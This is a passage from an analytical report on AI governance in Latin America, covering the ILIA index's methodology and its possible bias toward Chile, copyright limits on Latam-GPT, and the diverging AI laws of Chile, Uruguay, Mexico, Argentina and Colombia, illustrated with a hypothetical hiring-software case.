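Training large models depends on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Press accounts of the 2026 edition give two figures for Brazil's share of the region's GPUs, 87.7% and 92%. El Español's *Chile lidera la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2026) gives 92% as Brazil's share of processing capacity, while TeleSemana gives both figures.

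The two figures for Brazil probably measure different things. Since 2025 the index has measured the number of GPU cards in each country separately from their combined speed. Brazil most likely has 87.7% of the region's cards and 92% of the capacity. If so, its cards are on average about 1.6 times as fast as those in the rest of the region.

In the 2025 edition, both figures count only the GPUs in supercomputers and clusters reported by SCALAC, a consortium for academic and research computing. Including commercial data centres may change the results considerably. Still, public research computing is extremely concentrated in Brazil, which had only about a third of the population of the 19 countries then in the index. Chile, the overall leader, was below the regional average on both GPU measures in 2025. Argentina leads in computing with ordinary processors (CPUs), according to Canal-AR's *ILIA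 2026* (2026), but CPUs are much less useful for training large models.

Brazil's own computing capacity is small by world standards, and TeleSemana puts Germany's at 29 times as much. Raúl Katz, a telecommunications expert formerly at Columbia University, argued at the launch that the region has enough infrastructure to run the AI applications it is likely to need until about the end of the decade. It could still lack capacity for training, because training a model takes far more computing at any one time than running it. Any regional plan to share training capacity will depend heavily on Brazil for now, unless other governments buy machines.

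### Documents and enforcement

The governance score depends more on documents than on enforcement. For the AI strategy indicator, the researchers award points for a recent date, a plan of action, mentions of gender and sustainability, and the rank of the authority that wrote the strategy. A presidency earns 100 points, a ministry 66.7 and an office 33.3. Because the budget is only one item among many, Chile could score 88.89 for a strategy that states no total budget. None of the new measures on this indicator covers whether officials have carried out the strategy.

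Similarly, an AI bill earns points whatever its content, so a strict risk-based law and a law meant only to promote the industry score the same. This measure was called "risk mitigation" in the 2024 edition. A country gets full marks for data protection if it has a law in force and an authority, regardless of how many inspectors the authority has or how often it issues fines.

Some parts of the score measure more than written policies. The cybersecurity measures cover working incident-response teams, and the researchers also look at the share of data centres that meet environmental standards. But other parts have little to do with governing AI. The share of renewable power, including hydroelectricity, counts towards ethics and sustainability, and Venezuela earned 78.4 points on that measure although the researchers found no AI strategy or AI bill there.

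For Burbano's purpose, the score can show which governments have not taken even the first steps. It is much less useful for distinguishing governments that apply their rules from those that have only published them. Figures on spending, inspections and resolved complaints would help more, but governments would have to collect them first.

### Is CENIA a fair judge of Chile?

Chile has come first in all four editions (Corvalán, *Chile lidera por cuarto año índice latinoamericano de IA*, 2026). CENIA has an interest in that result because it helps carry out the policy it is scoring, and because Antonia Moreno, the index's executive secretary, is also CENIA's head of public advocacy. She highlighted Chile's lead when the 2026 results appeared, according to Cooperativa's *Vanguardia chilena en IA bajo examen* (2026).

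The index does have safeguards. ECLAC's staff, not CENIA's, gathered the strategy data. An advisory committee of 70 people from 18 countries helped validate the information and had ten days to comment on a draft of the 2025 edition. Outsiders can use the published weights to check the arithmetic, as with Chile's governance score above, but some inputs, such as enrolments on the course platform Coursera, are not public.

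The 2025 edition also reports several weaker results for Chile. It came fifth in adoption, 13th in software development and 17th for the share of women among AI authors. It ranked tenth of 19 in cybersecurity, where the scores come from an outside source, the Global Cybersecurity Index 2024. Cybersecurity is too narrow a subject to confirm or refute Chile's overall rank, but CENIA still published the result.

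Outright manipulation therefore seems unlikely. Design choices are a more serious concern, because they can favour a country without anyone intending it. Dividing by population helps small, well-connected countries against Brazil, which leads the region in total computing power. The new adoption formula also helped Chile, adding about 1.5 points to its total in 2025, compared with about 0.5 for the average country, by the same rough calculation as for Venezuela. Still, there are good reasons to count generative AI, and Chile would probably have come first anyway, since it led two of the three dimensions and was second in governance.

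The corrections to the 2024 scores are harder to judge. They widened Chile's lead over Brazil from 3.8 points to 5.9, so the original mistakes had understated that lead, which counts against the idea that CENIA was tilting the results. But the printed correction for unicorns cannot be right either. It gives Uruguay 52.84 points and Cuba 39.27, although neither has a unicorn and the index's own formula should give them zero. Perhaps the researchers printed the wrong column. An audit by someone outside Chile would settle such questions better than more assurances from CENIA.

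### Latam-GPT and the copyright limit

CENIA also leads the development of Latam-GPT, an open language model for the region. The index's researchers present it as an example of a shared public good that no country could easily produce alone. TeleSemana reports that the developers made agreements with those who could provide the large amounts of training text they needed to reflect how people in Latin America write. This data sharing produced a trained model, a more concrete result than most of the ministers' joint products have had so far.

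The agreements also limited its scale. To train a model, developers have to copy texts so that software can analyse them, a practice known as text and data mining. The researchers found that the lack of specific rules on this practice creates a risk of lawsuits and makes training within the region more restricted and more expensive. Developers who want to avoid that risk have to negotiate access, and a collection built one agreement at a time will be smaller than one gathered freely from the web.

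Speakers at the launch of the 2026 edition proposed rules that take account of research needs. A copyright exception for non-commercial research would let universities use more text, but it would weaken the position of authors and publishers who might otherwise charge for it. Each country would also have to pass the exception separately. Until then, a regional project can lawfully hold a text in one country and face a claim for copying it in another. The ministers could help by agreeing on a model clause, since their first Roadmap already called for recommendations on training data that address copyright.

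## How Chile, Uruguay, Mexico, Argentina and Colombia have diverged since 2023

All five countries have changed president since their ministers signed the Santiago Declaration, in which they promised to study whether their countries needed AI laws. Javier Milei took office in Argentina in December 2023, about seven weeks after the summit. Claudia Sheinbaum followed in Mexico in October 2024, Yamandú Orsi in Uruguay in March 2025 and José Antonio Kast in Chile in March 2026. Gustavo Petro's term in Colombia ended in August 2026.

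The five countries disagree mainly about whether to pass a risk-based law, which sets stricter duties for AI uses judged more dangerous and bans the worst. The European Union adopted such a law in 2024, and the governments of Chile and Colombia then proposed their own versions. Uruguay has relied on its data-protection law and Mexico on a set of principles. Argentina has favored light regulation, hoping to attract investors.

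### Chile's bill and the plan to replace it

Chile's science ministry is in charge of the national AI policy, which runs from 2021 to 2031. The government revised it in 2024, mainly to strengthen the part on ethics and governance. The text, Ministerio de Ciencia's *Aprueba actualización de la "Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial"* (2025), appeared in the official gazette on 28 January 2025. The policy's action plan has 177 initiatives across 14 ministries, according to *Proyecto Ley IA* (2025), a slide presentation on the policy and the AI bill.

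The policy is one of the clearer examples of the regional process influencing national policy. Officials wrote that they had drawn on the results of the Santiago summit, on UNESCO's readiness assessment involving more than 300 people, and on an online consultation with 640 participants. The assessment probably mattered more than the summit, since UNESCO carried it out between June and September 2023, before the ministers met.

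President Gabriel Boric sent Congress a risk-based bill on 7 May 2024. In the accompanying message, Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia's *Mensaje de S.E. el Presidente de la República* (2024), his government put the UNESCO Recommendation first in its account of the bill's background. It argued that developers needed legal certainty and that the speed, autonomy and opacity of AI systems had outrun traditional regulation. The original bill had four levels of risk:

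| Level | Which uses | Consequence in the 2024 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Subliminal manipulation, generic social scoring, building face databases by indiscriminate scraping, judging emotions at work or school, among others | Ban |
| High | Uses with a significant risk of harm to health, safety, basic rights, the environment or consumers | Seven sets of duties, from risk management to human oversight |
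| Limited | Uses with a minor risk of manipulating, deceiving or misleading the people who deal with them | People must know that they are dealing with a machine |
| No evident risk | The rest | General principles that apply to every operator |

The bill also exempted national defence and allowed exceptions to its ban on remote biometric identification, for example for police work. To encourage innovation, it let public bodies set up controlled test environments where companies could avoid administrative fines if they followed an agreed plan. It also included a copyright exception for text and data mining. The lack of such an exception limited Latam-GPT's training data.

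Chile's Chamber of Deputies cut the AI bill from 32 permanent articles to 18 and removed a proposed technical council (Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara, 2025, *Ley de inteligencia artificial*). The bill then went to the Senate. Ximena Lincolao, science minister in Kast's new government, called it "incongruous" and too close to European legislation centred on prevention and prohibitions, T13 reported on 30 August (*El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley*, 2026). She planned to replace the whole text with one that encourages investment and innovation, looking to the United States and Singapore. In September she took a delegation to Washington to study other countries' standards and governance (Corvalán, 2026, *Con visitas a la NASA y a la Casa Blanca*).

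By early November she had a draft, but the finance ministry, the president's advisers and the ministry that handles relations with Congress all raised legal, technical or fiscal objections, according to Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026). One proposal would have let technology companies write off 100% of their investments for tax purposes at an accelerated rate, at a cost to the treasury.

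The Senate's committee on science and technology voted unanimously to back the general idea of the existing bill after waiting for a government replacement that did not arrive. CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* reports that the committee provisionally set 4 December as the deadline for amendments, including the government's. The vote sends the bill to the full Senate but gives little indication of how much of it will survive. A bill has to pass this stage before anyone can amend it, so even a senator who wants to rewrite every article can vote for the general idea.

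Three months before Kast took office, Amunátegui and his two co-authors, who teach law and mathematics at the Universidad Católica, made the case against the bill that the government later made. They compared a framework law on AI to a "framework law on electricity" and argued that the danger comes from how AI is used. A chatbot that answers customers raises questions of consumer law, they wrote, while one that assists in surgery raises questions of medical liability. They proposed amending each sector's laws and leaving supervision to the regulators who already know that sector.

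Their chatbot example partly supports the bill, because a risk-based law also treats the same technology differently depending on its use. Their objection works better against general-purpose models, which have too many uses to fit one risk level. They also pointed out that legislators had given the future data-protection agency broad new powers over AI without clearly increasing its budget. They still want public bodies to have an AI system audited before spending money on it, and citizens to receive an intelligible explanation when the state uses one to make decisions about them. Experts interviewed for *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley de IA* (Corvalán, 2026) similarly asked whether the government's plan could cut bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected.

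The agency is a weak point for either version. Chile passed a new data-protection law in 2024, due to take effect on 1 December 2026, and the agency was due to be operating by 1 June. Marusic's *La difícil implementación de la ley de protección de datos personales* (2026) reported that in August the agency still did not exist and associations of large companies were asking for a delay because of the legal uncertainty. In November, Congress postponed the law's start to 15 October 2027, according to 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026). Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026) explains that the bill that reached the Senate's constitution committee left companies' substantive duties unchanged. El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026) reports that the final version also brings forward the appointment of the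 agency's council, and that the government expects the agency to explain before October how it will apply the law.

Chilean legislators agree more easily on narrow harms. In July 2026 the Chamber approved in general a separate bill on deepfakes, with 128 votes in favour. The bill recognises a "right to digital integrity" and sets requirements for platforms and content creators, according to Cooperativa's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026).

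### Uruguay and the Council of Europe convention

Uruguay has changed course least. A November 2023 law made AGESIC, the government's digital agency, responsible for preparing a national AI strategy. The agency completed the strategy, which covers 2024 to 2030, under President Luis Lacalle Pou. Orsi's government comes from the opposing coalition but has continued to work through AGESIC.

Uruguay's binding rules on AI come mostly from its 2008 data-protection law. The law gives people the right to challenge a decision that significantly affects them if it rests on automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of their personality, such as performance at work. They can also ask for the criteria and the program behind the decision. An advantage of this approach is that the law and its regulator already exist, while Chile is still waiting for its AI law and its data agency.

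The best objection to relying on data-protection law is that it covers only some of the harm from AI. It does little about a system that gives dangerous advice without using personal data, and most of its duties fall on the organisation that uses a system instead of the company that built it. The regulator that would investigate misuse also sits within AGESIC, the agency that promotes AI in government, although it has technical autonomy.

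In 2025 Uruguay signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first international AI treaty meant to be legally binding. The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, and it opens many of its treaties to other countries. Argentina, Mexico and Uruguay took part in negotiating this one. The convention requires states to assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, give people effective remedies, consider bans on uses they find incompatible with those values, and report on what they have done.

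The regional declarations lack duties of this kind, but signing the convention is not enough to create them. Uruguay will be bound only once it has ratified the convention and the convention is in force, which takes five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe members. A state that ratifies must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, it can either apply the convention's obligations or address the risks by other suitable means, so Uruguay could ratify without passing a risk-based law.

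### Mexico's principles at home and abroad

Members of Mexico's Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills since 2020, ranging from measures on deepfakes to a general national law. Some would first amend the constitution to give Congress express power to legislate on AI. President Sheinbaum's government has emphasized the 2026 Chapultepec Principles more than these bills. The science ministry wrote the principles with the Agency for Digital Transformation and Telecommunications, which Sheinbaum created. The principles promote human responsibility, transparency, accountability and personal data protection, according to *México llama a fortalecer la cooperación regional* (Vazquez, 2026).

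The Principles are guidelines that cover many of the same subjects as the UNESCO Recommendation. Their main practical use is probably inside the government, where the agency can apply them to its own projects. In July 2026, the science minister, Rosaura Ruiz Gutiérrez, argued that rules alone would not be enough and that countries that cannot turn knowledge into innovation will remain dependent. She pointed to Mexico's planned national supercomputer, Coatlicue, and a national computing cluster.

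She was speaking in Mexico City, where Mexico's foreign ministry had organised a regional meeting of a United Nations initiative on AI and human development. At the meeting, foreign minister Roberto Velasco called for international governance based on ethics, inclusion and human rights, according to ABC Color's *México llama a construir una IA con enfoque ético* (2026). Mexico therefore remains active in regional AI diplomacy.

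Mexico's domestic institutions make this diplomacy less convincing. In March 2025 a new data-protection law replaced the 2010 law, and the government's anti-corruption ministry took over enforcement from INAI, an autonomous institute. The new law lets people object to automated processing that evaluates them without human involvement and significantly affects their interests. But a member of the president's cabinet now decides whether a company or a government supplier has broken the law.

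### Why Argentina changed course

Argentina's previous government had been moving towards UNESCO's approach. In June 2023 it published recommendations for trustworthy AI in the public sector, and in October it signed the Santiago Declaration. Javier Milei became president that December and set out to cut regulation of all kinds. In May 2024 he met the heads of OpenAI, Google, Apple and Meta in California and presented Argentina as a future centre for AI, with energy, land in a cold climate and few rules.

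Argentina relies mainly on an investment law rather than an AI law. The incentive scheme for large investments, which Congress approved in 2024, is open to technology projects worth at least 200 million dollars. It offers them lower taxes and guarantees that tax, customs and currency rules will not get worse for 30 years. In October 2025 OpenAI and the energy company Sur Energy signed a letter of intent for a data centre that could cost up to 25 billion dollars. The letter does not oblige either company to build it, and cheap energy and the tax guarantee may matter more to such a project than the absence of an AI law.

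Argentina's government argues that a country with little capital should not discourage the companies that have it, and that early rules will fit the technology badly. Europe's difficulties in regulating general-purpose models lend some support to the second point. But investors in a data centre and people affected by an AI system need different things. Exported computing services will mostly serve users abroad, while Argentine job applicants and patients will be subject to systems built anywhere in the world.

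Argentina has also expanded the state's use of AI while regulating companies lightly. In July 2024 the security ministry created a unit to patrol open social networks and predict offences from past crime data. Amnesty International's Argentine branch warned that surveillance on that scale would lead people to censor themselves. The economic case for light regulation does not apply to this unit, because the government does not need foreign investors to run it.

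The Montevideo declaration names no signatories, so it is impossible to tell whether any of this kept Argentina away. There is better evidence that Argentina has distanced itself from multilateral commitments in general. It dissociated itself from the United Nations' Pact for the Future in September 2024, days before the Montevideo summit, and stayed out of the Ibero-American AI alliance in 2026. It objected to the Pact because of the UN's wider political programme, in which AI was only one subject. Milei's distrust of such agreements probably explains more of Argentina's behaviour than any disagreement about AI ethics.

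### Colombia after Petro

Colombia's AI policy is CONPES 4144, which the national council for economic and social policy approved in February 2025. It assigns 106 actions to public bodies up to 2030, and the National Planning Department tracks their progress. Unlike most of the region's AI strategies, it has a budget, but a CONPES document guides the government and creates no duties for companies.

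Legislative deadlines have hindered several attempts to pass an AI law in Colombia. The title of Senate bill 442 of 2025 included the aim of "ethical and sustainable" AI development. The report for the bill's first debate, Senado de Colombia's *Informe de ponencia para primer debate al proyecto de ley número 442* (2025), is dated 18 June 2025, two days before the session ended. Under the constitution, a bill that has not had its first debate by the end of the session lapses. In late July, Petro's government introduced a risk-based bill, number 043 of 2025, which would make the science ministry the national authority for AI. Its supporters wanted clear limits before harmful uses became common. However, a ministry that mainly funds research may not be the right body to inspect companies.

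Congress did pass a narrower measure that July, Law 2502, which raises the penalty for impersonation when the offender uses AI. Colombia's data-protection regulator had already issued a circular in August 2024 telling organisations to study the likely effects before processing personal data with AI if the risk is high.

CONPES 4144 stays in force after the 2026 election unless the new government changes it, which it can do without Congress. A Colombian bill can last for two annual sessions at most, so Petro's bill has until 20 June 2027 to pass if it had its first debate before June 2026. If it lapses, a supporter would have to reintroduce it.

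| Country | Main instrument | Who is in charge | Passed or pending | Effect of the latest change of president |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | National policy to 2031 | Science ministry | Risk-based bill in the Senate; data law delayed to October 2027 | Government wants to replace the bill |
| Uruguay | Strategy for 2024–2030 and data law of 2008 | AGESIC | Council of Europe convention signed | Continuity |
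| Mexico | Chapultepec Principles and data law of 2025 | Digital agency and science ministry | Dozens of AI bills introduced | New digital agency; autonomous data regulator abolished |
| Argentina | Investment scheme and data law of 2000 | Spread across ministries | Investment scheme passed in 2024 | Turn from ethics guidance to attracting investors |
| Colombia | CONPES 4144 | Planning department with the science and technology ministries | Law on AI impersonation passed; risk-based bill introduced in 2025 | New government can revise the policy without Congress |

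Brazil's Senate approved a risk-based bill in December 2024 that sets fines of up to 50 million reais (about 9 million dollars) per violation, roughly six times the maximum in Chile's bill.

### One hiring tool in five countries

Suppose a company in Spain sells software that ranks job applicants by reading their CVs and scoring recorded interviews, and employers in all five countries buy it.

Chile's bill would affect the company most. The Senate lists employment among the areas with stricter duties. Under the 2024 text, the company would have to manage risks throughout the product's life, control the quality of its training data, write clear technical documentation and keep automatic records. It would also have to make the results understandable, let trained people supervise the system, and meet standards of accuracy and security. If the system failed to meet these rules, the company would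 have to switch it off or withdraw it. Employers would have to monitor it in use. If the software scored applicants' emotions from their faces, the ban on judging emotions in workplaces might apply, though it is unclear whether a job interview counts.

The maximum fine is 20,000 monthly tax units, or roughly 1.5 million dollars. It is less clear whether Chile could impose it on this seller, because the 2024 text covered foreign providers whenever people used a system's output in Chile, but the Senate's recent summary, as CNN Chile reports it, refers to operators domiciled in the country. For now none of this applies, and the employer mainly has to follow a 1999 data law. From October 2027, applicants will also be able to object to significant decisions based on automated processing.

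In Uruguay, a rejected job applicant can already challenge the decision and ask how the software reached it. The employer has to answer, so it will need help from the software's seller. It should also assess the effects on privacy before using a tool that profiles people's performance. Uruguay's data law can also apply directly to a foreign company that offers services to people in Uruguay or analyses their behaviour.

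A job applicant in Mexico can object if software evaluates her without human involvement. An employer may avoid this rule by having a recruiter review the software's ranking, even if the recruiter almost always accepts its recommendations. The Chapultepec Principles would support telling her about the software and making a person responsible for the result, but they include no penalty she could invoke if the employer fails to do so.

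In Colombia, an employer that uses software to decide who gets an interview needs each applicant's prior and informed consent to use their data. The employer should also carry out the impact study described in the data regulator's circular, since such software plausibly poses a high risk. The regulator can fine those who break the data law up to 2,000 monthly minimum wages. Petro's bill would add duties for the software's seller if Congress passed it.

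Argentina's data law gives the applicant the least specific protection. Its rule against relying only on automated profiles covers only court decisions and administrative acts, so it would help someone applying for a public post but not for a private-sector job. However, the regulator's 2019 criteria let her ask for the logic behind a fully automated decision. She can also sue under the general anti-discrimination law, but she would first have to find out that the software had treated her unfairly.

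Existing laws in all five countries put most of the burden on employers, who usually cannot inspect the models they buy. None of the five data laws requires the seller to test a model for bias before first selling it. A seller that wants one product for the whole region could still prepare for the strictest rules by keeping records, testing for bias and leaving a real decision to a recruiter. At present, its customers are more likely than any of the five governments to require these steps, through their contracts.
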